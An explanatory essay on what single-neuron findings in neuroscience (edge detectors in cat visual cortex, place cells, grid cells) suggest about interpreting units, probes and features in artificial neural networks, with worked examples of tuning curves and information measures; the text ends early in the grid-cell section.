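# What edge detectors, place cells and grid cells suggest about interpreting artificial neural networks

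## Neurons, units and what it means to be selective

Interpretability researchers study which properties of an input show up in an artificial neural network's internal numbers, and how the network gets from those numbers to its output. They took much of their method from neuroscience. During the twentieth century, neuroscientists learned to record from single nerve cells in living animals and found that some of them respond to simple things. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that fire for edges at a particular angle. Others later found place cells, which fire when an animal is in one part of a room, and grid cells, which fire at points on a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Interpretability researchers follow the same routine when they pick one element of an artificial network, vary the input, plot the response and label the element a "curve detector".

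A method made for studying brains may not deserve the same trust when applied to artificial networks. To judge how much of it works there, we first need to define some terms.

### Firing rates and activations

A neuron (here always a biological nerve cell) sends signals mostly as spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. To measure a neuron's firing rate, an experimenter places a fine electrode next to the cell, counts the spikes in a window of time and divides by the window's length. For example, 20 spikes in half a second is a firing rate of 40 per second. The same stimulus rarely produces the same count twice, so the experimenter presents it many times and averages the results.

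An artificial network consists of units. Each unit turns a list of incoming numbers into one outgoing number, its activation:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are weights, $b$ is a constant offset and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit might have two inputs, the brightness of one patch of an image and the brightness of the patch to its right, with weights +1 and −1 and no offset. A bright patch (0.9) beside a dark one (0.2) gives 0.7. Swapping the patches makes the sum −0.7, which $f$ turns into 0. Two equally bright patches also give 0. The unit therefore responds only to an edge that runs from bright to dark, left to right. In a real network, a training algorithm adjusts the weights, often millions or billions of them, until the network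 performs its task, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the units respond to.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, compares a unit's weighted sum to the voltage of a neuron below its firing threshold, and its activation to a firing rate. The comparison is rough, but close enough that researchers can apply many of neuroscience's analyses to networks. Artificial units are far easier to measure than neurons. Most networks contain no noise, so the same input always gives the same activation, and Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, points out that a researcher can record every unit's response to as many stimuli as they like.

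### Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers

Convolutional networks process images. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a small patch of pixels. The network applies the same weights at every position, so if one unit responds to a pattern in the top left corner, another responds to the same pattern in the bottom right. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. Engineers modelled the main operations of these networks on two cell types from the cat's visual cortex.

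Recurrent networks handle sequences. At each time step, the units receive the new input and their own activations from the previous step, which gives the network a memory. Researchers who train networks to track position during movement often use recurrent ones.

Transformers underlie today's language models. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back:

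$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \text{layer}(h_{\text{before}})$$

Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward part, built of units like the one above, processes each token separately. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so what an early layer added can still be present many layers later. This matters when deciding which part of a network computed what.

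### Receptive fields and tuning curves

The spiking of a visual neuron depends on only a small part of the scene, called its receptive field (Solla, 2006, *How Do Neurons Look at the World?*). For a unit in a convolutional network, one can calculate the receptive field exactly from the wiring. If every unit takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of the layer below, first-layer units have receptive fields of 3 × 3 pixels, and second-layer units have receptive fields of 5 × 5.

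The receptive field is where a stimulus has to be for the neuron to respond. To find out which stimulus works best there, experimenters vary one property and record the response at each value. *Tuning in to How Neurons Distinguish between Stimuli* (Inman, 2006) describes the classic case of stripes flashed in front of a cat's eyes. Vertical stripes strongly activate one set of neurons, horizontal stripes strongly activate another, and diagonal stripes moderately activate both. Plotting one neuron's average response against the angle of the stripes gives its tuning curve, which is typically bell-shaped.

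The numbers for an average neuron of this kind appear in Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*. They use measured averages from the primary visual cortex: 39 spikes at the best orientation, a bell with a standard deviation of 22.2°, and a floor at 16% of the peak. The spread from trial to trial follows a Poisson distribution, which makes the standard deviation the square root of the mean. Working the curve out at a few angles gives this:

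| Degrees from the best orientation | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean spike count | 39 | 32 | 19 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Standard deviation across trials | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Different stimuli can produce the same count in one neuron. A count of 19 fits stripes turned 30° in either direction from the best angle, and fainter stripes at that angle might produce it too.

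Butts and Goldman examined when it is justified to name such a neuron after its peak, the orientation that excites it most. For each orientation, they calculated how far the neuron's responses narrow down which orientation the animal is looking at. For a neuron with a generic bell-shaped tuning curve and little noise, the best-encoded orientations lay 37° to either side of the peak, close to where the curve is steepest and a small rotation changes the response most. With four times the noise, the best-encoded orientation was the peak. Neurons with the average values in the table were noisy enough for this to hold, so the peak is a fair label for them. Most artificial units have no noise. Butts and Goldman did not study artificial networks, but their result loosely suggests that naming a unit after whatever excites it most may be less justified in a network than in the cortex.

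### Selectivity and invariance

Selectivity is how much more strongly a neuron or unit responds to some inputs than to others. A simple index is the difference between its strongest and weakest responses divided by their sum. The neuron in the table scores about 0.7. A cell that fires equally for everything scores 0, and one that doesn't fire at all for its worst stimulus scores 1. A complementary property, invariance, is how little the response to the preferred stimulus changes when other features of the input change, as when a face neuron responds to a face whatever the lighting.

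Both depend on what the experimenter thought to vary. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a search for a neural response to the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to redness will look exactly like a response to ripeness, however many recordings the experimenter makes. Adding a variety that can be green when ripe lets the experimenter hold colour constant, and the supposed ripeness signal then disappears.

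Pohl and colleagues also give a measure of how much a response reveals about a property. They call it sensitivity and define it as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

where $H(s)$, the entropy, is one's uncertainty about the property $s$ beforehand, and $I(s;r)$, the mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty which the response $r$ removes. Suppose that stripes come in four equally likely orientations, which makes two bits of uncertainty. A unit that outputs 1 for vertical and 0 for the rest is as selective as a unit can be, yet it removes only 0.81 bits, for a sensitivity of 0.41. A unit that outputs 1 for vertical and horizontal alike looks much less tidy and removes a full bit, a sensitivity of 0.5. (If the only thing one wants to know is whether the stripes are vertical, the tidy unit wins easily, with a sensitivity of 1.) So selectivity and informativeness can come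 apart even in a toy with four stimuli.

### Population codes, decoders and features

If a second untidy unit outputs 1 for vertical and for one of the diagonals, the two activations together identify all four orientations, though neither unit does so alone. This is a population code, in which several neurons or units carry information jointly.

Researchers look for information about a variable by fitting a decoder, a model that predicts the variable from a whole list of activations. Interpretability researchers call a decoder a "probe". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the common version, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations without changing the network. If the classifier predicts the variable well on new examples, the activations contain information about it.

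A flexible decoder can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the standard check, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train a second probe on a control task with random labels, then subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), for example, probes for the colour of an object scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in six language models, counting an answer as correct if it was among the probe's ten best guesses. The control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99, higher than the real ones in all six models. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by learning which labels are common. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity", but this is a property of the probe and is unrelated to how sharply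 a unit responds.

According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), neuroscientists safeguard their analyses by removing the variance that nuisance variables explain and by comparing models of neural responses with a noise ceiling, the part of the response that repeats across identical trials. A noiseless network has no such ceiling, which makes it harder to judge whether a middling score is good.

A feature, in interpretability, is a property of the input that a network represents. (Neuroscientists often use the word for the property out in the world.) Researchers often look for features as directions in activation space, meaning particular weighted combinations of many units, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large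 learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \mathbf{c} + z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_m\mathbf{d}_m$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant vector, each $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction of one feature, each $z$ is the strength of that feature on the present input, and almost all the $z$'s are zero. One can then draw a tuning curve for a feature just as for a unit. But the dictionary is partly a product of the tool. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that the activity can be decomposed in other ways, and that separately trained autoencoders can differ in the individual features they find.

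### Four claims about a unit

Suppose that a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and let X be "taken indoors". It is easy to slide between four claims about it:

- A unit responds to X.
- A decoder can recover X from the network.
- The network uses X.
- The unit computes X.

To show that a unit responds to indoor scenes, researchers need to compare its activations on indoor and outdoor photographs while holding everything else fixed, which is hard. If people photograph cats indoors more often than dogs, for example, a unit with a higher average activation on indoor photographs may be responding to cats instead.

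A decoder can sometimes recover X even when no single unit is selective for it. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every neuron that was selective on its own and could still use the remaining neurons to decode what the task involved. Failing to find an "indoors" unit is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks that information.

A network can also encode information that doesn't affect its output. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change or delete it and check whether the output changes. For example, they could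 remove the "indoors" signal and check whether the network labels more cats as dogs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, describes this kind of causal test as the typical follow-up to probing.

The strongest claim is that the unit computes X, and a successful intervention does not settle it. In a transformer, a unit in layer 20 may respond to X because layer 3 wrote X into the residual stream. The unit is then passing on something computed elsewhere, but switching it off could still spoil the answers. Animal experiments raise a similar difficulty. When researchers abruptly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the sudden silencing also upset circuits downstream, so the immediate collapse did not reliably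 show what the region itself does. Removing an attention head from a transformer can instead understate its contribution, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss.

The weights of the two-input edge unit above show what it computes. For a large network, Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, and to predict which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should not. This is a much stricter test than finding a tidy tuning curve, and a good deal of work on selective units in both fields does not attempt it.

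### Shared tools under different names

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, turn to neuroscience for a framework and methods with which to interpret artificial networks. Anyone who reads across the two fields has to do some translating, because neuroscientists and interpretability researchers often do much the same thing and call it something else:

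| Neuroscience | Interpretability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Probe | A fitted model that reads a variable from activity |
| Mixed selectivity | Polysemanticity | One neuron or unit responds to several things |
| Lesion or silencing | Ablation or patching | Disabling or replacing a part to see what changes |

Some terms from the two fields match more closely than others. A probe is a decoder, but polysemanticity usually refers to unrelated features that share a unit, while neuroscientists mostly study mixed selectivity for combinations of variables within one task. Patching, in which a researcher replaces a unit's activation with the one it produced on a different input, is more exact than any lesion.

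Shared names do not show that the tools work, and Lindsay argues that artificial networks are the place to find out, because every prediction about them can be tested quickly. She ranks the possible outcomes of an analysis from worst to best: it produces nothing interpretable, it gives an intuition, it suggests a specific experiment, or someone runs that experiment and the prediction holds. The Transmitter's *Trading places* is more pessimistic. It cites results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with its size, and others showing that an intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. The usual case may be easier, and researchers can establish that one unit responds to edges without understanding the whole network. Still, these results are a reason to hold the early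 successes to Lindsay's highest standard, starting with the recordings from the visual cortex that made selective neurons famous.

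## Edge detectors in the visual cortex

Until the late 1950s, researchers usually recorded visual activity from people's scalps or from the surface of a cat's cortex, according to Wurtz (2009). These recordings mix the activity of huge numbers of cells. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel at Johns Hopkins University instead placed an electrode next to one cortical cell at a time and looked for whatever made it fire.

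Ganglion cells in the retina send visual signals to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the middle of the brain, and geniculate cells pass them on to the primary visual cortex, or V1. Stephen Kuffler, who ran the laboratory, had already mapped ganglion cells with small spots of light and found round receptive fields with two opposing zones. In an "on-centre" cell, light in the middle raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it. "Off-centre" cells do the reverse. The receptive fields of geniculate cells have the same layout. Hubel and Wiesel planned to use the same spots on cells further along the pathway.

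### The edge of a glass slide

Hubel and Wiesel's first full paper, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), describes experiments on 24 cats. They lightly anaesthetised each cat and gave it a muscle relaxant to keep its eyes still, which meant ventilating it artificially. They widened its pupils with atropine and advanced a sharpened tungsten wire into V1. They used a modified ophthalmoscope to shine shapes directly onto the retina, usually for about a second. For some tests, they projected the shapes onto a screen in front of the cat.

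Hubel's Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), describes about a month of failure, in which spots produced almost no response from cells. He and Wiesel then made an unusually stable recording of one cell that lasted nine hours. For the first three or four hours they could not get it to respond clearly, but it began firing rapidly as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot into the ophthalmoscope. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it did so only when the line was within a narrow range of angles. In Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See*, Wiesel, aged 97, recalled that they worked this out by changing the orientation of the slide's edge.

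For months, Hubel and Wiesel worried that their results were an optical artefact. Hubel thought the best evidence against this was that several cells along a single electrode track responded best to different angles. A flaw in the cat's eye or in the projector should have made all the cells favour the same angle.

Hubel and Wiesel left the accident out of the 1959 paper, which proceeds in order from spots to slits. The accident is still worth knowing about because someone who tested these cells only with spots could reasonably have concluded that most of them barely respond to light.

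The paper is based on 45 cells, each studied for between two and nine hours, out of several hundred recorded. One cell responded weakly to a spot 1° across (about the width of a little finger at arm's length) in the centre of its receptive field, and did not respond to an 8° spot that covered the whole field. A slit of light 1° wide and 8° long made it fire strongly when vertical and not at all when horizontal. Mapping the receptive field showed why: light on a narrow vertical strip in the middle excited the cell, and light on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit fits inside the strip, but a horizontal one covers a little of the strip and a lot of the inhibitory areas, so the excitation and inhibition cancel.

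### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, extended the work to 303 cells in 40 cats. They classed 233 as simple and 70 as complex.

A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, as a geniculate cell does, but the boundaries between them are straight parallel lines instead of circles. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between excitatory and inhibitory regions. The cell is "simple" in practice because its responses are predictable. An experimenter who has mapped the regions with small spots can work out roughly how the cell will respond to a slit, an edge or a moving bar. The stimulus has to be in the right place as well as at the right angle, and shifting it sideways usually reduces the response sharply.

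Hubel and Wiesel could not characterize complex cells with spots of light, so they had to try one shape after another until something worked. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a thin horizontal slit anywhere in a field 3° across. Its response fell off quickly as they widened the slit, whereas it should have grown if the cell had been adding up light over a region. Tilting the slit by a few degrees also weakened the response. Another cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere along about 16° of the visual field. Complex cells are therefore selective for orientation and largely invariant to position, at least within their receptive fields.

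The split between 233 simple and 70 complex cells is uncertain, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and mapped their regions less carefully. They acknowledged that some of these might have proved complex on further study. They also reported that turning a slit by more than 5–10° usually greatly weakened or abolished a simple cell's response. This is much sharper tuning than in the average curve that Butts and Goldman used, where a 10° turn reduces a neuron's spike count by less than a tenth. Hubel and Wiesel published individual spike traces rather than averaged counts, and they may have spent more time on sharply tuned cells.

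### A circuit on paper

Geniculate cells have round receptive fields, while simple cells in the cortex have elongated ones. To explain the difference, Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each simple cell takes its input from geniculate cells whose receptive fields lie in a row.

Suppose that five on-centre geniculate cells, with their centres in a vertical line, all excite one cortical cell. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that a slit over a geniculate cell's centre raises its output by 2, and a slit that crosses only its surround lowers it by 1. A vertical slit along the row covers all five centres, for a total of +10. A horizontal slit through the middle of the row covers one centre (+2) and crosses the surrounds of the two neighbouring cells (−1 each), for a total of 0. The cortical cell therefore responds to the vertical slit and not to the horizontal one, although none of its inputs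 prefers an orientation. Hubel and Wiesel thought that off-centre cells on either side might strengthen the inhibitory flanks, since simple cells respond less to diffuse light than a single row of on-centre cells would explain.

In Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, a complex cell takes input from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation and whose receptive fields are slightly offset from one another. If the simple cells prefer vertical edges, a vertical edge anywhere in the combined area excites at least one of them, which tends to excite the complex cell. A horizontal edge excites none of them.

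They had indirect evidence for this. When the electrode went straight down through the cortex, cell after cell had the same best orientation. They concluded that V1 contains columns, roughly half a millimetre wide at the surface, each with a single orientation, so the cells that would have to connect are already neighbours. Complex cells were also rare in layer 4, where most geniculate fibres end and where simple cells were plentiful, as one would expect if simple cells come earlier in the chain.

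But Hubel and Wiesel had not observed the connections in their two diagrams, which they called "obviously tentative". Almost twenty years later, Hubel still described the exact wiring behind orientation selectivity as unknown. He also doubted that pooling simple cells could explain direction selectivity. About half of complex cells fire much more when a line moves one way than the other, and he thought this required delayed inhibition. In *Specificity of Monosynaptic Connections from Thalamus to Visual Cortex*, Reid and Alonso (1995) recorded from geniculate cells and simple cells at the same time. They found direct connections mainly where the "on" or "off" regions of the two receptive fields matched, much as the 1962 diagram requires. This is good evidence for the row of geniculate inputs, though other circuits in the cortex may sharpen the tuning.

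### The Gabor function

Hubel and Wiesel drew receptive fields as maps of crosses (excitation) and triangles (inhibition). The standard mathematical description of a simple cell's receptive field is now the Gabor function, a set of stripes that fades out from the middle:

$$g(x,y) = A\,\exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f u+\varphi)$$

$$u=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta, \qquad v=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

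Here $x$ and $y$ are positions in the visual field, $u$ is the distance from the centre measured across the stripes, and $v$ is the distance measured along them. Light excites the cell where $g$ is positive and inhibits it where $g$ is negative. The other symbols are the parameters that researchers fit to each cell:

- $A$ is the overall strength of the response.
- $x_0$ and $y_0$ give the centre of the receptive field.
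- $\theta$ is the direction across the stripes, so $\theta=0$ gives vertical stripes.
- $f$ is the number of stripe cycles (one excitatory stripe plus one inhibitory stripe) per degree of visual angle.
- $\varphi$ is the phase, which shifts the stripes under the fading envelope. A phase of 0 puts an excitatory stripe in the middle with inhibitory flanks, which suits a slit of light. A phase of 90° puts a boundary in the middle, which suits an edge.
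- $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ set how far the field extends across the stripes and along them.

We can predict the cell's response by modeling it as an artificial unit. The unit multiplies the image's brightness at each point (relative to the background) by the value of $g$ there, adds the results, and outputs zero if the total is negative. Many trained image networks have units with similar weights in their first layers, and algorithms that learn to reconstruct natural photographs from a few active elements also learn similar filters.

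The formula shows why a long receptive field is more selective for orientation. If $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are both half a cycle, a grating (a pattern of evenly spaced stripes) whose spacing matches $f$ produces 71% of its maximum response when turned 15° away from the best angle. If $\sigma_v$ is twice as large, it produces only about 27%.

A complex cell needs more than one Gabor function. The usual model takes two with phases 90° apart, squares both totals (before setting any negatives to zero) and adds them. As a grating slides sideways, one total follows a cosine and the other a sine, and

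$$\cos^2\psi+\sin^2\psi=1$$

for every position $\psi$ of the grating. The sum therefore stays constant while the grating moves, and still falls when it turns. It is a tidier version of the pooling that Hubel and Wiesel drew in 1962. Since neurons cannot fire at negative rates, a literal version would need four simple cells instead of two.

### The method in six steps

Other researchers could copy the procedure in these papers as well as build on the findings. It has six steps, some of which Hubel and Wiesel took much further than others:

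| Step | 1959 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a neuron | 45 cells, from several hundred recordings | 303 cells, with constant visual stimulation during the search so as to catch silent ones |
| 2. Vary a stimulus | Spots, slits and edges at different positions and angles, still or moving | The same, plus dark bars and more complicated patterns |
| 3. Plot the tuning | Maps and spike traces, but no curve of firing rate against angle | Best angle to within 5–10°, but still no curve |
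| 4. Name a type | Declined, because the sample was small and perhaps biased | Simple and complex |
| 5. Test invariance | Brightness, and the two eyes in some cells | Position, the two eyes and depth of anaesthesia |
| 6. Propose a circuit | Brief remarks on convergence | Two wiring diagrams, both untested |

The fourth step is riskier than it looks, because a name can imply a theory. Hubel and Wiesel later found cells that stop responding when a line is too long, and called them "hypercomplex" because they thought they were the next stage after complex cells. Dreher then found cells with the same property that were otherwise simple cells. By 1981 Hubel thought the name awkward and preferred "end-stopped", which describes the response without implying how the cells are wired.

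Results at the fifth step can depend heavily on technique. In 1959, only nine of the 45 cells responded to each eye on its own, so most cells in V1 seemed to receive signals from only one eye. In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel first found the best stimulus for the dominant eye, then showed it to the matching spot in the other eye, and finally to both eyes together. With this more careful method, they found that 84% of cells received signals from both eyes.

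Hubel and Wiesel showed that cells in V1 respond to oriented edges, and they proposed a way the cortex might compute orientation. They did not show that cats use these cells to see edges, because in both papers they recorded from the cells without silencing or stimulating them to see how the cat's behavior changed. The phrase "edge detector" suggests a purpose that neither paper tested.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

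Hubel and Wiesel speculated that a higher-order cell receiving input from several complex cells might respond to a whole shape wherever it fell on the retina, but they had not recorded from any such cell.

Horace Barlow, a British physiologist, went much further in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He proposed that describing how single neurons respond to and influence one another is enough to explain what the nervous system does. He thought perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word. In his account, the faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its "trigger feature" is present. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard model of the visual system to the same tradition.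 In that model, early neurons pick out oriented lines, later ones combine them, and single neurons at the top encode a hand or a friend's face.

If Barlow is right that each neuron has a meaning of its own, the six steps can in principle reveal everything important by finding those meanings, but the recordings from V1 do not establish a claim that strong. His interpretation of the firing rate is hard to apply even to a simple cell, because different stimuli can produce the same rate. This may matter less for the neurons much later in the pathway that Barlow was mainly writing about, but the evidence from V1 also gives his view little support there. The rival view that the brain relies on population codes later gained support.

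### How much of V1 fits the description?

In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, Bruno Olshausen and David Field (2005) estimated how much of V1's activity the classical account leaves unexplained. They estimated that researchers had sampled and characterised about 40% of the kinds of neurons in V1, and that models explained 30–40% of the variance in those neurons' responses. Multiplying the two gives 12–16%, which leaves roughly 85% unexplained. The calculation is crude (for example, it assumes that models explain nothing about the unsampled neurons), but most of V1's activity would remain unexplained even if both estimates were 1.5 times as large.

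Olshausen's lecture slides attribute the trouble to biased sampling, biased stimuli, biased theories, neglect of context and "ecological deviance", meaning that laboratory conditions are unlike natural ones. Sampling is biased because a metal electrode most easily picks up neurons with large spikes. Hubel and Wiesel warned in 1959 that they might have missed small cells and cells that are silent without a stimulus, and the constant stimulation in their 1962 experiments was partly a remedy. They then reported that every healthy cell they recorded responded to some visual stimulus, though for a few cells it took hours to find one.

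A large survey by the Allen Institute gives a very different picture. For *A Large-Scale Standardized Physiological Survey Reveals Functional Organization of the Mouse Visual Cortex*, de Vries, Lecoq and colleagues (2020) recorded nearly 60,000 neurons in 243 awake mice. They used calcium imaging, in which a protein makes active neurons glow under a microscope, to find quiet neurons as well as busy ones. The mice saw gratings, small spots, photographs and film clips. When the researchers grouped the neurons by which stimuli they responded to reliably, the largest group was neurons that responded reliably to none of them. According to the Allen Institute's summary, fewer than 10% of the neurons behaved as the textbook account predicts.

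There are several reasons not to apply this startling figure directly to the cat. Mice have much coarser vision. Only one of the six brain areas in the survey was V1, and the unresponsive group was larger in the higher areas. Every mouse also saw the same stimuli, whereas Hubel and Wiesel spent hours fitting a stimulus to each cell, so a neuron that looks unresponsive in the survey might have responded to something outside the standard set. The recording method matters too. *Reconciling Functional Differences in Populations of Neurons Recorded with Two-Photon Imaging and Electrophysiology* (Siegle et al., 2021) compared calcium imaging with electrodes in mice shown the same stimuli, and found a larger share of responsive neurons with electrodes. This could be because imaging misses weak responses, or because electrodes miss quiet neurons, as Olshausen and Field had worried.

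The classical account probably describes many cells in V1 of cats accurately, but it doesn't show how common such cells are across the visual cortex. A researcher who looks for cells that respond well to lines can find a hundred orientation-selective cells and still learn little about what share of all cells are orientation-selective.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, defend single-neuron tuning on different grounds. They argue that because firing rates cannot go below zero and spikes use energy, the most energy-efficient way for two neurons to encode two independent variables is often for each neuron to encode one. A single neuron's tuning can then reveal which variables the brain uses and hint at how it solves a task. They count simple and complex cells among the successes because these cells helped researchers understand convolutional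 networks. They concede that their thesis needs much more work for vision, where researchers do not know the brain's algorithm and often cannot even define the task. Much of their argument concerns the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, the region where place cells were found.

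## Place cells and grid cells in moving animals

Hubel and Wiesel held a cat's eyes still and controlled what it saw, but researchers looking for neurons whose activity depends on an animal's location had to let it move around. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky, at University College London, used electrodes to record from the hippocampus, a brain structure beneath the cortex, as rats moved around. Rats with a damaged hippocampus do badly in mazes and often ignore changes in their surroundings. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suspected that these rats had lost their "cognitive map", an internal representation of the layout of their environment.

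### Eight neurons out of 76

In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) described 76 neurons from 23 rats. They attached a small device to each rat's skull to lower up to eight electrodes into the hippocampus. They put the rat on a raised platform of 24 × 36 cm, with a white curtain on three sides and a view of the laboratory on the fourth. They watched it walk, eat, groom and sleep, and exposed it to clicks, odours, moving lights and touches.

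They could not interpret 31 of the neurons, 15 of which hardly fired at all. Another 21 fired during certain movements, 14 seemed to vary with arousal or attention, and two seemed to depend on what the rat expected. The remaining eight fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing in one direction.

The clearest of the eight neurons fired only when the rat was in one of two neighbouring positions and an experimenter was holding it firmly by the shoulder, which looks odd by later standards. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky coaxed or pushed the rat around the platform, and at each stop they left it alone for a few seconds, held it, and let go. Holding it at most other stops had no effect, and neither did leaving it alone in either of the two positions. The response disappeared when they turned off the lights. They plotted the neuron's firing rate over time, with letters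 marking the stops, but did not map its firing across the platform.

Eight neurons are weak evidence that the hippocampus contains a map, especially since several fired only when the animal also saw or felt something specific. The platform was also too small to separate the effects of place and direction well. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky called their evidence preliminary, and most of the support for the idea came from later recordings in larger spaces.

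### Location is not a stimulus

An experimenter who shows a cat a stripe knows what the stimulus was and when it appeared. With a rat, the experimenter instead records the animal's location and infers from the pattern of firing that the neuron depends on it. But rats have no sense organ for location. They have to work it out from sights, smells, textures and their own movements, and a supposed place cell could be responding to any one of these.

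O'Keefe and Dostrovsky tried to rule out simpler explanations. They moved striped cards in front of the rat to look for a visual receptive field like those in V1. They regularly found such fields in the cortex above the hippocampus, but not in the neuron described above. No single object in the room was large enough to stay on roughly the same part of the retina as the rat turned between the two effective positions. For many of the place neurons, they also rotated the platform to test for smells and textures, switched off noisy machines and blocked parts of the view. None of these changes reliably affected the neurons' firing. Two neurons did respond differently after drastic changes, such as removing the curtain, but by then the rats were exploring as if they were somewhere new.

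O'Keefe and Conway (1978) repeated this kind of test with four controlled cues. Some place cells depended on just one or two of the cues, while others kept their firing fields as long as any two remained. No single cue can explain the firing of the second group, so location is a much better description of what those cells respond to.

Invariance is a large part of the evidence for calling a neuron a place cell, whereas in V1, researchers tested for invariance after finding which stimulus a neuron responded to most strongly.

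### Rate maps and bits per spike

A moving rat chooses its own path, so it spends longer in some spots than in others. Suppose that a neuron fires 20 spikes in a corner where the rat rests for 20 seconds, and 10 spikes in the middle of the floor, which the rat crosses in 2 seconds. Counting spikes would make the corner look like the neuron's favourite place. Dividing by time gives 1 spike per second in the corner and 5 in the middle. A rate map shows this ratio across the whole floor, which researchers divide into small squares called bins:

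$$r_i = \frac{\text{spikes in bin } i}{\text{time spent in bin } i}$$

It is a tuning curve with two input dimensions instead of one.

Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, derived a formula for how much a neuron's firing reveals about a measured variable such as location. They treated the neuron as a communication channel whose input is the variable and whose output is the spikes. In its per-spike form, the formula is

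$$I=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{r_i}{r}\,\log_2\frac{r_i}{r}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time the animal spends in bin $i$, $r_i$ is the firing rate there, and $r$ is the average rate over the session.

Suppose that a rat spends equal time in 16 bins, and that a neuron fires at 8 spikes per second in one of them and never in the others. The average rate is 0.5, so $r_i/r$ is 16 in the active bin. That bin contributes

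$$\tfrac{1}{16}\times 16\times\log_2 16 = 4 \text{ bits per spike}$$

and the silent bins contribute nothing. Four bits is exactly the information needed to pick one bin out of 16. The peak rate makes no difference: at 80 spikes per second, each spike still carries 4 bits, though the neuron provides ten times as many bits per second.

If the neuron fires equally in four bins, the score falls to 2 bits. Background firing can reduce the score even more. Adding just 1 spike per second in each of the 15 silent bins lowers it from 4 bits to about 0.5, although the rate map still has an obvious peak.

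The formula works equally well for running speed or head direction. Both often vary with location, so a high score for location does not show that location drives the neuron. The score also depends on the number of bins. If researchers divide the same floor into 64 bins, a neuron that fires in only one of them scores 6 bits.

### A lattice across the floor

Much of the input to the hippocampus comes from the entorhinal cortex. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's laboratory in Trondheim had already found neurons there that fire when a rat is in any of several separate places, but saw no regular pattern in their arrangement. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, found a regular pattern after moving the rats to a circular arena 2 m across.

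The size of the arena mattered because a hexagonal lattice with spacing $a$ has one point for every $\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}a^2$ of floor. With a spacing of 70 cm, a 1 m square box fits two or three points, which are consistent with many arrangements, while the 2 m wide circle fits about seven.

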